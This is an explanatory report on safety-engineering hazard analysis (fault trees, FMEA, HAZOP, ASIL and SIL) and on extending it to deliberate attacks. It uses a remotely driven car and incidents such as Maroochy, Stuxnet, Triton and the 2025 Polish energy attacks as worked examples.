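# Hazard analysis that counts malicious intent as a cause of accidents in safety-critical systems

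## What does an ordinary hazard analysis look for?

In hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, engineers look for the states in which a machine, vehicle or plant can hurt people, so that they can remove those states or guard against them. They do this before the system goes into service and again when they change it. The best-known methods are decades old and were developed around accidental failures, such as a valve sticking, a relay burning out or a programmer getting a condition wrong. Security specialists handled deliberate acts, such as someone jamming the valve, with their own methods.

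Networks have made this split harder to justify. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess point out in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) that an attacker had to be fairly close to a conventional system but can reach the safety-critical parts of a connected one remotely. Some engineers therefore extend the hazard analysis to include deliberate harmful acts as causes. They keep most of the ordinary method, so this report describes that first.

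### Terms, and a car with nobody in it

A remotely driven car with an empty driving seat sends camera video over a radio link to an operator at a desk, who sends steering and braking commands back the same way. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, note that the usual definition of remote driving requires no self-driving ability on board. If the link drops, nothing in the car can drive it. Many current designs use the simplest solution, a monitor in the car that detects the loss and brakes to a standstill. In this example, a person steps into the road ahead, and the car has to stop.

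Harm is the injury to that person. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions, whatever brought it about. Here, the hazard is that the car is moving and nothing will make it brake. The unfavourable condition is the person in front; on an empty road the same hazard might pass without harm. A cause is whatever brings the hazardous state about. A failure is one kind of cause, in which a component or function stops working as specified, for example when a brake actuator seizes. Other causes involve no failure. For example, low sun can hide the person from the operator while every part of the car works as specified. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent the hazardous state or limit the harm, such as the link monitor. The standstill it produces is the car's safe state, the condition the car falls back to when something goes wrong.

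Safety standards define "hazard" in different ways, as the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, found when it compared six of them in 2016. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), on machinery, defines it broadly as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the standard for car electronics known as ISO 26262, defines it more narrowly. According to *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of the standard's terms, a hazard is a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the system under study. A note to the definition states that this restriction comes from the standard's scope and that the general meaning is wider. A car that was heading for a person and could not brake would fall outside the narrow definition if nothing in the car had malfunctioned. The broad definition does not specify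 a cause, so analysts can ask what else could lead to the same state.

### The order of work

Before looking for hazards, the team writes a system definition, which sets out the system's functions, boundary, interfaces and environment. For the remote car, it would specify whether the operator's desk and the mobile network lie inside the boundary, how fast the car may go and on which roads. The team then identifies hazards and rates the risk of each by combining the probability of harm with its severity. The ratings determine which safeguards the design needs and how much care they require. Finally, the team gathers evidence from tests, calculations and reviews that the safeguards do what the analysis assumed. For cars, ISO prescribes the first steps in this order: system definition, hazard analysis and risk assessment, then a safety concept.

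A recent example shows why the last step is needed. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses a system similar to the remote car, in which a central computer steers driverless delivery vans around a depot. The vans stop if the link breaks or lags by more than three seconds. The paper bases this limit on the claim that a van at its top speed of 15 mph takes three seconds to cover the 10-metre range of its on-board sensors. But 15 mph is 6.7 metres per second, so the van would cover 20 metres in that time, twice the sensors' range. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic would find the error, as would a single test run.

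Safeguards can also create hazards, which sends the team back to an earlier step. For example, if a remotely driven car stops when its radio link fails, the driver behind cannot see the failure and may not brake in time. Brettin and colleagues studied this using about 186,000 moments from recordings of real urban traffic in which one vehicle was following another. They simulated the front vehicle braking firmly to a standstill and the driver behind reacting. With a reaction time of one second, 8 to 9% of the scenes ended in a rear-end collision. With two seconds, it was 49% or 73%, depending on the model of the driver. Halving the front car's braking reduced the two-second figures to 19% and 35%, but lengthened its stopping distance towards whatever was ahead. The simulation leaves out how often links drop, so these figures don't measure crashes per year, but they do show that stopping immediately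 is a poor safe state to use in every situation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes a British standard for remote operation that requires enough self-driving ability on board to carry out a safe manoeuvre when the link degrades or fails.

### Fault tree, FMEA and HAZOP

The methods differ mainly in where they start. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes top-down methods, which work from a hazard back to the faults behind it, from bottom-up methods, which work from a fault to the hazards it can produce.

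A fault tree goes top-down. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top and traces it through gates to its basic causes. The output of an OR gate occurs if any one of its inputs occurs; an AND gate needs all of them. For the remote car, let the top event $T$ be "the car does not brake for the person", and keep only three basic causes:

- $B$: the brakes fail
- $L$: the radio link drops
- $M$: the link monitor does not trigger the fallback braking

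Either the brakes fail, or the link drops and the monitor misses it:

$$T = B \lor (L \land M)$$

The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic causes that are enough to produce the top event. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives a standard procedure for finding them. It starts with the top event and replaces each gate by its inputs, putting each input of an OR gate in its own row and keeping the inputs of an AND gate together in one row. Here the OR gate gives two rows, $B$ and the AND gate. Replacing the AND gate turns the second row into $L, M$. No gates remain, so the minimal cut sets are $\{B\}$ and $\{L, M\}$. $\{B, L\}$ would also produce the top event, but it is not minimal because $B$ alone is enough.

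The cut sets already tell the designer something: the brakes are a single point of failure and the link is not. Probabilities add the rest. If the three causes are independent,

$$P(T) = P(B) + P(L)P(M) - P(B)P(L)P(M)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the brakes fail on one occasion in 100,000, the link drops on one in 100 and the monitor misses a drop one time in 1,000. Then $P(T)$ is about 2 in 100,000, and each cut set contributes half. The link fails a thousand times as often as the brakes but adds no more to the danger, because the monitor catches nearly every drop. This calculation assumes that the link and the monitor fail independently. If one blown fuse disables both the radio and the monitor, multiplying their failure probabilities gives far too low a figure. ISO calls this a common cause failure, and safety engineers put a good deal of effort into finding them.

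Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, goes bottom-up. The analyst takes each component or function, lists the ways it can fail, and works out what follows. Nigam and colleagues give the usual columns. One row for the remote car, again with invented scores, might look like this:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
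| Brake when the link drops | No braking command | Car rolls on with nobody driving | Timer fault in the monitor's software | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 |

The three scores normally run from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means the failure is hard to notice. The product of the scores, called the risk priority number, ranks the rows by importance. An FMEA is good at finding single points of failure such as the brakes, but less good at finding pairs like $\{L, M\}$, because each row starts from one thing going wrong.

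The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s, according to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025). A team of people from different disciplines goes through the design, applies a fixed list of guidewords to each flow or function, and asks what each deviation would mean. Take the flow "braking command from operator to car". "No" means the command never arrives. "Late" means it arrives after half a second, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled another 7 metres. "Less" means weaker braking and a longer stop. "More" means the car brakes harder than the operator asked, and the driver behind may run into it. The guidewords are deliberately crude, so that the team also considers deviations that nobody had in mind.

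### HARA, SIL and ASIL

The automotive procedure is called hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes it in three steps. Analysts list the possible malfunctions, consider each one in different driving situations to see where it becomes a hazardous event, and rate each event on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well the people involved can still avoid the harm, with C3 meaning they mostly cannot.

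The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. ISO defines four levels, from A, the least stringent, to D. If none of the three ratings is zero, a sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A lower sum gets the label QM, for quality management, which is not an ASIL and requires only ordinary good practice.

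For the remote car on a busy town street, hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h has a severity of S3. People cross in front of cars all the time, so exposure is E4. Nobody is on board to press the pedal, so controllability is C3. The sum is 10, so the braking function needs ASIL D. With an attentive safety driver in the seat, controllability might improve to C2, which would lower the level to ASIL C. The sum doesn't include the probability that the brakes fail. Exposure measures how often people cross in front of the car, and the ASIL sets how unlikely brake failure has to become.

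Pandey and colleagues ran a HARA on their depot vans using four guidewords: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. It yielded six safety goals and eight hazardous events, all of them collisions with a pedestrian. One goal is that an emergency stop be available at all times. They rate this goal QM when the vans drive below 10 mph and people stay out of their zone, ASIL A when the vans drive faster, and ASIL C when the vans drive faster and people may walk anywhere. They attribute the ASIL C rating to life-threatening severity, high exposure and low controllability. The top class on all three scales would have given ASIL D, so at least one must be rated a class lower, but the paper gives only the resulting levels. This is a common difficulty with published HARAs, because the classes are judgements and readers need to see them to dispute them.

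Outside the car industry, the corresponding term is safety integrity level (SIL), from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems that ISO adapted for cars. There are four levels, and SIL 4 is the strictest. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, each level has a band of permitted failure probability. The band is 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 for SIL 1, and 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. Jahanian works through a shutdown function with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. Its probability of failing on demand is about 4.5 in 100,000, and about 95% of that comes from a single cut set, in which both valves fail. This probability is within the SIL 4 band, but to qualify for SIL 4 the function must also meet the standard's requirements for the development process.

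### Which causes count

ISO 26262 covers two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures happen because parts wear out or break, like the seized actuator. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or manufacture, like a timeout that lets the car travel twice as far as it can see. According to the Volpe Center, the parent standard also has designers consider shock, vibration, temperature and electromagnetic fields.

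A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm caused by systems in which nothing has failed. Neurohr and colleagues summarise its subject as insufficient specifications, performance limits and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is wrong use that a designer can expect from people who intend no harm, such as an operator driving too fast for the delay on the video link. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 directive, also refers to risks from intended use or "any reasonably foreseeable misuse". Some newer methods, including STPA, look for unsafe control actions and do not have to start from a failure.

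Nobody intends the accident in any of these cases. Deliberate harm was left to security, a separate discipline with its own techniques and vocabulary. An attacker is anyone, inside or outside the organisation, who acts on the system to cause harm. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system that an attacker can use. A threat is a deliberate harmful act that someone might commit against the system. Nigam and colleagues write that safety and security work with "very different mind-sets" and often meet only late in development, when there are few ways left to resolve a conflict between them.

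The hazard analysis of the depot vans shows this division. Pandey and colleagues list eight causes of a collision, all of them faults or losses: lost obstacle detection, lost braking, unintended acceleration, a lost link, an intermittent link, blind depot sensors, a faulty prediction and an unavailable emergency stop. Yet their requirements for the van's communication system include "robust cybersecurity measures to protect against unauthorized access". They say they applied the four guidewords to every functional requirement. Applying "loss of function" to this one gives a van that accepts its trajectory from an unauthorized party, but the hazard table has no row for that.

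## Why does an attack escape an analysis built on failures?

A failure-only analysis counts failures, errors and foreseeable misuse as causes, but not deliberate acts. Adding the missing row to the depot vans' hazard table would be quick, but the ratings, calculations and safeguards around it would still rest on assumptions that do not hold for attackers. Such an analysis normally assumes that causes arise at random, that redundant parts fail separately, that a part in working order does no harm, that sensors report the true state of the plant, and that nobody attacks the safeguards. Attackers and security researchers have broken each of these assumptions on real equipment.

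### Causes arise at random

A failure has a rate. Engineers can count how often radio links drop and enter the figure in a fault tree. For the remotely driven car, the invented figures gave about 2 chances in 100,000 that the car does not brake for a person. Now suppose someone with a radio jammer waits by the road until a person steps out. On that occasion the link is certain to drop, so $P(L)$ rises from 0.01 to 1 and

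$$P(T) = P(B) + P(M) - P(B)P(M) \approx 0.001$$

That is about 50 times the earlier figure, and the person with the jammer has not even touched the monitor.

An attacker's choice of timing can also make the exposure rating in a HARA too low. Suppose the car so rarely crosses a railway line with a train coming that the situation is rated E1. Losing the brakes there is still S3 and C3, so the sum is 7 and the event requires only ASIL A. That is reasonable for a random fault, which will hardly ever coincide with a train, but an attacker can wait for one. E4 would be a fairer rating for an attack, raising the sum to 10 and the level to ASIL D.

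A large coordinated cyberattack hit Poland on 29 December 2025, during a spell of frost and snowstorms. The targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. At the farms, the attackers wrecked the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator. The operator could no longer control the sites remotely, but they kept generating. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to wipe the computers. A minister spoke at the time of coming "very close" to a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. However, CERT Polska found that even losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised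 the grid.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* made public an attack that did stop machinery that morning. The target was a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. The attackers reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that both sites used, and spent a week exploring the plant's network. On the 29th they switched several industrial controllers to "stop" and, according to plant staff, set passwords that kept the operators from restarting them. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

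Maintenance was under way at the time, so the plant blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew what else had happened that day. A failure-only FMEA of such a plant would normally have a row for one controller stopping, with an occurrence score based on hardware records. That row would not cover several controllers stopping on the same morning, locked with passwords that nobody at the plant knows.

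### Redundant parts fail separately

Designers who cannot make one channel reliable enough install several. Take three channels, any one of which can shut a machine down, and suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail on the same demand is one in a billion:

$$0.001^3 = 10^{-9}$$

Experienced engineers distrust this figure because of common cause failures. To correct for them, engineers usually assume that some fraction of each channel's failures affects every channel. With a fraction of 5%, the probability rises 50,000-fold, to about 5 in 100,000, but engineers can still base it on records of past failures.

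Now let all three channels accept the same maintenance password. Let $a$ be the probability that, when the demand comes, someone who has the password has disabled them. Then

$$P = a + (1 - a) \times 10^{-9}$$

The one-in-a-billion figure holds only if $a$ is far below one in a billion. If $a$ is one in 10,000, then so is $P$, and adding a fourth channel with the same password does not lower it. On the day of an attack, $a$ is 1. Maintenance records don't provide a value for $a$, because it depends on who has a grudge and who wrote the password down. Giving each channel its own password helps, unless the attacker finds all three passwords in the same file.

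The Polish farms were separate sites. If each lost its link to the grid operator on one random day a year, independently of the others, the chance of 30 losing it on a given day would be about 1 in $10^{77}$. A storm could also make the failures dependent, but these sites were linked by shared logins. CERT Polska found factory-default credentials on several kinds of damaged equipment, and notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. It could not establish how the attackers first got in at every site, because they had wiped the devices at the entrance to each network. The shared logins still mattered, since an operator's computer with a different administrator password survived when the attackers failed to break that password.

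### A part in working order does no harm

In early 2000 the new sewage control system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and pumping stations lost contact with it. The cause was Vitek Boden, a former site supervisor for the contractor that had installed the system. The council had refused him a job. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that he drove around the area at least 46 times with stolen radio equipment and sent commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, and killed marine life. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the cost at A$176,000 for the council and more than A$500,000 for the contractor.

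The pumps carried out the commands they received. When the contractor's investigator traced false messages to pumping station 14, he went there and found it working, with no sign of tampering. The messages came from Boden's equipment, which was using the station's address. An FMEA that covered only failures would have a row for "pump does not run", with causes such as a burnt-out motor, a blocked inlet or a lost radio link. Staff who checked for those causes would find nothing wrong. In practice, the staff blamed installation errors and reinstalled all the software, but the settings kept changing.

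The contractor confirmed on 16 March that a person was causing the faults, five weeks after the first offence in the criminal case and, by Idaho National Laboratory's dating, nearly two months after the trouble began. Knowing the cause did not prevent the large overflow on 26 March. At his trial Boden argued that system malfunctions or staff errors could explain some of the messages. The jury convicted him on 30 counts and he received two years in prison. According to the case history in Queensland Judgments, the appeal court considered whether the evidence supported the verdicts and set aside six of them, so some of the acts were hard to prove even after a long investigation.

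In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek demonstrated the same weakness in a car when they took control of functions in a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist drove it on a highway (Fortune, 2015). *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes a brake maintenance function meant for use in a workshop. The car would run it on command while moving slowly, and the brakes did not work until it had finished. An FMEA row for "brakes do not respond" would list leaks, worn parts and electronic faults, but would miss a brake unit that correctly performs a legitimate function at the wrong time.

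The demonstration hurt no one, which made it an awkward case for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The summary of reported failures in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the form that opened its investigation, shows no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths, and a single entry under "Other" for the demonstration itself. The manufacturer had by then begun to recall about 1.4 million vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the manufacturer states that it has not determined that the vulnerability is a defect in the legal sense. It also points out that the attack took extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle of this kind and a long time to write the code. These requirements make an attack less likely, but they apply to developing it. Once Valasek and Miller had developed theirs, they could use it against similar cars anywhere in the United States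 until the manufacturer and the mobile network blocked it.

### Sensors report the true state of the plant

Operators and control programs act on readings, and a hazard analysis often counts those readings as a safeguard because it assumes someone will see a rise in pressure. Stuxnet, malicious software that came to public attention in 2010, attacked this safeguard at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's centrifuges spin very fast at close to a vacuum, and extra gas pressure puts stress on their rotors. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that the centrifuges broke so often that the plant depended on a protection system. Its valves shut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate. When several shut-offs in one group drove the pressure up, another valve let the excess gas out.

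An early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers of this protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control room screens showed normal operation while the pressure rose. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the code closed valves in six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a module. That could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

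A failure-only analysis would include faulty sensors, since "Pressure sensor stuck at one value" is a standard FMEA row. The fault is normally detected because the reading stops fluctuating or disagrees with the sensor next to it. But if all the sensors replay the same 21 seconds of real readings, the readings fluctuate normally and agree with each other. The row's reassuring detection score would therefore be wrong for this cause. The fault tree would also underestimate the risk, because it would multiply the small probability of false readings by the small probability of closed valves as if they were independent, although here the same code produced both.

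A later version attacked the centrifuges by changing their rotors' speed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes a sequence that sped the motors up for 15 minutes, towards a speed at which the rotors would probably fly apart. It then waited about 27 days and slowed the motors down for 50 minutes. Each sequence also switched off the warnings that should have alerted the operators.

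The damage the malware did is uncertain, and there is better evidence of what it could do. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials put ordinary breakage at up to 10% a year, or roughly 70 a month for a plant with about 8,700 centrifuges. Losing 1,000 in a few months is well above that rate, but a bad manufacturing batch could also have caused it. Albright and colleagues thought this unlikely but did not rule it out, and they could not confirm that the plant used the equipment the code targeted. A year later the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), which had published their assessment, stated without qualification that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner, writing in 2013, still considered the outcome unclear because outsiders did not know how many controllers the code had infected.

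### Nobody goes after the safeguards

Many plants have safety controllers, separate from those that run production, that shut the process down when they detect dangerous conditions. In 2017 attackers installed malware known as Triton on such controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In an indictment made public in March 2022, the US Department of Justice charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. According to the department, the attackers designed the malware so that the plant could run in an unsafe state while appearing normal, which would have let them damage the plant and injure people nearby.

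The malware caused a fault, and the safety controllers responded by shutting the plant down, twice. There are no reports of injuries. FireEye, a security company that investigated, reported in December 2017 that the controllers had compared the program on their redundant processors and found a mismatch. Redundancy helped here, but the comparison detects only differences between copies, so it would have found no mismatch if the attackers had put the same working code on every processor. According to a 2019 article by Martin Giles in *MIT Technology Review*, the first shutdown was mistaken for a mechanical glitch, and the owners called in investigators only after the second.

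A calculation based only on failures would miss an attack on the logic unit in Jahanian's shutdown function. Nearly all of the function's failure probability comes from its two valves, so a designer who wanted to improve it would buy better valves. But an attacker who can rewrite the logic unit's program can defeat the function without either valve failing. The fault tree includes a broken logic unit as a basic cause, with a very small probability, but not a working one that runs an attacker's program. The same attacker may also be able to cause the danger that the shutdown guards against, so that danger is no longer a separate chance event.

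Other attackers have also targeted safeguards, such as the protection system that Stuxnet took over. At two of the farms in Poland, the attackers deleted files from protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. CERT Polska found that the relays shut down and would not restart.

An attacker can also use a safeguard that still works, as the Germanwings co-pilot did in 2015 when he kept the captain out with a cockpit door built to stop hijackers. The remote car's safeguard is easier to misuse, because anyone who jams the car's link can make it brake to a standstill, and can do so when another car is close behind. The rear-end collision rates that Brettin and colleagues simulated are averages over ordinary traffic, so they don't account for an attacker who picks a moment when a collision is more likely.

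### Could an analyst simply write "wrong command"?

Defenders of the ordinary methods have a good reply to much of this. A competent analyst can write "wrong command" or "command at the wrong time" in the table and leave the cause open. Guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late" don't specify causes either. The sewage overflows whether a pump stops because of a software fault, a tired operator or Vitek Boden, and the design needs some way to prevent the overflow. An analyst could have found the hazard in the Jeep's brake maintenance function without thinking of hackers, by asking what happens if a mechanic starts the function by accident while the car is rolling. Some engineers go further and argue that intent makes no difference to the analysis.

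The reply therefore largely succeeds as a way of finding hazards, at least in principle, but in practice analysts tend to write down causes that fit their method. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018), in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, analysed remotely driven vehicles for an underground mine, first in the ordinary way and then including deliberate acts. They report that the first analysis missed hazards because "the root causes were not considered to be failures". They do not list those hazards, so a reader cannot judge whether a more skilled team would have found them. They also note that IEC 61508, the general standard, already recommends analysing reasonably foreseeable malevolent acts, so an analysis limited to failures falls short of the ordinary rules too.

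The reply works less well once the hazard is in the table. The analyst will base the occurrence score for "wrong command" on software faults and operator errors. The usual safeguard against a corrupted message is a checksum, a number computed from the message so that the receiver can detect changes. A 16-bit checksum lets through about one randomly corrupted message in 65,000. An attacker who knows how to compute it gets every message through, yet the row would look closed because it lists a safeguard. The row would also cover only wrong commands, whereas Stuxnet combined them with false readings and Boden combined them with silenced alarms. An analyst could list those combinations too, but would normally dismiss them as too unlikely to matter.

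Repair is another difficulty because an attacker, unlike a broken part, can respond to the technician. At Maroochy, the investigator changed his program to exclude messages from the false station 14. Abrams and Weiss recount that the intruder briefly shut the investigator's computer out of the network and continued under another station's number. At the smaller Polish heating plant, staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers remained in the network until after 10. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings, which is sensible for a faulty controller. The reset shortened the outage, but according to CERT Polska it also erased the logs that could have shown what the attackers had done.

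## How is the system definition extended to hostile people?

Analysts look for hazards in the system as defined, so anyone or anything missing from the definition is unlikely to be identified later as a cause. The EU (2013) regulation on railway risk assessment requires companies to start from a system definition and look for hazards "on the defined system". The definition must cover the system's purpose, functions, boundary, interfaces, environment and existing safeguards, as well as the assumptions that limit the assessment. The regulation's examples of environment include heat, shocks, vibration and electromagnetic interference. A railway company could cover every required item without mentioning anyone who wants to cause a crash, and nothing in the later steps would prompt the team to consider such a person.

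Car makers work in a similar way. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) takes its description of the vehicle's surroundings from the system definition. It then considers hazards set off by malfunctions or by operation outside the system's limits, including in bad weather. Someone tampering with the vehicle could cause either, but the analyst has no reason to consider such a person. Security analysts also start from a system definition. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) defines a vehicle system and its operating environment before listing threats, so safety and security teams could share one definition.

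### People, natural events and interfaces

Hänninen and colleagues therefore make their first change in the system definition, where they add intentional misuse and sabotage to failures and foreseeable misuse as causes of accidents. They then extend the parts of the definition that cover the environment and the interfaces, using three lists as a guide.

The list of people includes a company's own staff, outside personnel, design authorities, subcontractors, competitors, litigants, the press, hackers, criminals and terrorists. The second list covers natural events and accidents, such as fires, storms, floods and transport accidents. The paper doesn't explain why these non-hostile events belong in an extension for hostile acts. One reason to include them is that an emergency can give people access they would not normally have. For example, if a fire alarm empties a control centre, an intruder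 may find the workstations still logged in.

The longest list covers interfaces and assets, including sensors, actuators, internal data lines, USB ports, login systems, mobile connections, printers, control centres and cloud services. It also includes the interfaces for configuration, monitoring, diagnostics, maintenance, testing and upgrades. A definition that describes only normal operation would easily omit these interfaces, although they often allow more than the ordinary controls do, as the Jeep's brake maintenance function did. Hänninen and colleagues also want the team to consider tampering during development, testing, production and maintenance, as well as during operation.

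### Seven classes of interface

A list this long needs some order. In a follow-up paper, Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues, in *A Systematic Way to Incorporate Security in Safety Analysis*, sort interfaces by how an attacker gets to them and how many systems the attacker can then affect:

| Class | Interface | Systems affected at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tampering possible | None |
| 2 | Physical tampering possible | Not stated |
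| 3 | Local interface that requires the attacker to be present | 1 |
| 4 | Local network, wired | Up to 254 |
| 5 | Local network, wireless | Up to 254 |
| 6 | Wide-area network, wired | Many, with no stated maximum |
| 7 | Wide-area network, wireless | Many, with no stated maximum |

The figure of 254 comes from internet addressing. On the common type of small network that the paper assumes, 24 of an address's 32 bits identify the network and 8 identify the device. Two of the combinations are reserved, which leaves

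$$2^8 - 2 = 254$$

This is a convention rather than a physical limit, and an engineer can configure a local network with far more addresses.

The number determines how much work an attacker has to do and how much trouble follows. Suppose a company runs 500 remotely driven cars. Someone who needs ten minutes at each car's diagnostic port (class 3) would take about 83 hours to tamper with all of them, and would probably be noticed. Someone who can send commands over the mobile network (class 7) might reach all 500 in a few seconds. The company may have a plan for recovering one car stopped in a junction, but it is unlikely to have a plan for recovering 500. According to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*, a flaw that has since been patched let hackers unlock and start every internet-connected vehicle from two large carmakers.

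The classes are rough, because Lisova and colleagues use $N$ for local networks, which they describe both as items within a system and as separate systems. A network of this class may connect the control units of one car or the control-centre desks from which operators drive dozens of cars. The class also describes the interface rather than the attack. A person with a jammer at the roadside attacks a class 7 link but affects only the cars within range, so the class is best read as an upper limit on an attack's reach.

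Class 1 needs the most caution, because a team that decides nobody can tamper with an interface will stop looking at it. A dishonest supplier could have altered a unit before sealing it, so even a sealed unit with no ports may not qualify.

### When a local interface is connected to a remote one

Classifying interfaces one at a time can be misleading, because data can pass from one interface to another. Lisova and colleagues call this a composability issue and give the example of a class 4 interface whose data also reaches a class 7 interface elsewhere in the system. The wired network looks local on the drawing, but it is part of a path that extends far beyond the building.

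A remote attacker can use the path to get in, as Valasek and Miller did with the Jeep, and a local attacker can use it to get out. For example, if a contractor puts a doctored update file on the control centre's wired network, the centre may send that file to every car. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* describes attacks that start at a car's Bluetooth connection and compromise a chain of control units one after another. An analyst who looked only at the Bluetooth connection would see a short-range link for phones and miss the control units that an attacker can reach through it.

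A single missing barrier created such a path in a truck brake controller. *Hacking the brakes on school buses & heavy trucks* (Laskov, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security researcher Ben Gardiner. The brake controls have to be isolated from a particular data line, except for a status signal from the anti-lock brakes. The Bendix EC80 controller lacked this isolation, so anyone on that line could send commands to the brakes. The product was recalled. A system definition copied from the intended design would have listed only the status signal.

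Lisova and colleagues advise thinking both bottom-up and top-down to find these paths, but they give no procedure. A team could record two classes for each interface: its own, and the highest class from which an attacker could reach it through other parts of the system. If the team claims that a barrier blocks a path, it should test that barrier.

### From interfaces to root causes

The classification is part of a longer search for the root causes of sabotage. Lisova and colleagues set out these steps:

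1. Identify the interfaces, using the system definition or an early description of the architecture.
2. Find out which technology each interface uses.
3. Assign each interface to one of the seven classes, and look for connections between local and remote ones.
4. List the different communication technologies and classify each of them, since interfaces of the same class may use different technologies.
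5. Identify the possible targets, starting from the attacker's first point of access.
6. Work out how someone could exploit weaknesses in each target so that the system fails, by drawing a fault tree that takes account of the layers of protection.

The search may turn up new risks that the company can't tolerate, or show that it has to reclassify risks it already knew about.

The paper's illustration of step 4 misclassifies wireless HART, a radio version of a protocol for industrial instruments, and a user of the method could easily repeat the error. It puts wireless HART in class 4, which is for wired local networks, but by the paper's definitions it belongs in class 5. Although both classes have the same limit of 254, the error matters because an attacker can reach a wireless network from outside a locked room.

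Step 6 has a more serious weakness, because it covers only the ways the system could fail. An analyst should also ask how someone could misuse each target while it works as specified, as Boden did with the pumps at Maroochy. The steps also depend on a complete and correct system definition, so they can't make up for an interface the team forgot to list.

### One car, two definitions

For the remotely driven car, a team can take the main parts from published work. Brettin and colleagues name the vehicle, the communication link and the operator's interface. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) give a finer breakdown in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, for cars that drive themselves some of the time. Their breakdown includes the vehicle's remote operation modules, the wireless network, the hardware and software of the operator's workplace, and outside information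 such as the weather. They state that the operator and the car's software share the objective of driving the car. Their safety measures for the control centre deal with fatigue, qualifications and working conditions. These are reasonable for an honest operator, but the extended definition can't assume every operator is honest.

The UK Law Commission's 2023 advice to the government on remote driving includes several of the hostile people missing from the system definition. The charity Sustrans warned of remote drivers who hold a grudge against their employer or take out their aggression after a bad day, and thought these more likely than terrorism. Others warned of intruders in the control centre. *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (2020) lists ways an attacker could get into a remotely operated robot: tampered supplies, software flaws,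 communication channels, stolen credentials and insiders. Once inside, the attacker may pose as the authorised operator.

With these additions, the two definitions might look like this:

| Part of the definition | Narrow | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Drive an empty car by remote control and stop if the link drops | The same |
| Boundary | Car, radio link, operator's desk | Also the control centre's building and network, the mobile network, the update server and the workshop |
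| People | Operators and road users who make mistakes | Also an operator with a grudge, an intruder, a dishonest technician, a supplier's programmer and a criminal with a stolen login |
| Interfaces | Video, driving commands, desk controls | Also diagnostics, testing, configuration, updates and phone pairing |
| Environment | Weather, poor coverage, radio interference | Also deliberate jamming and covered cameras |
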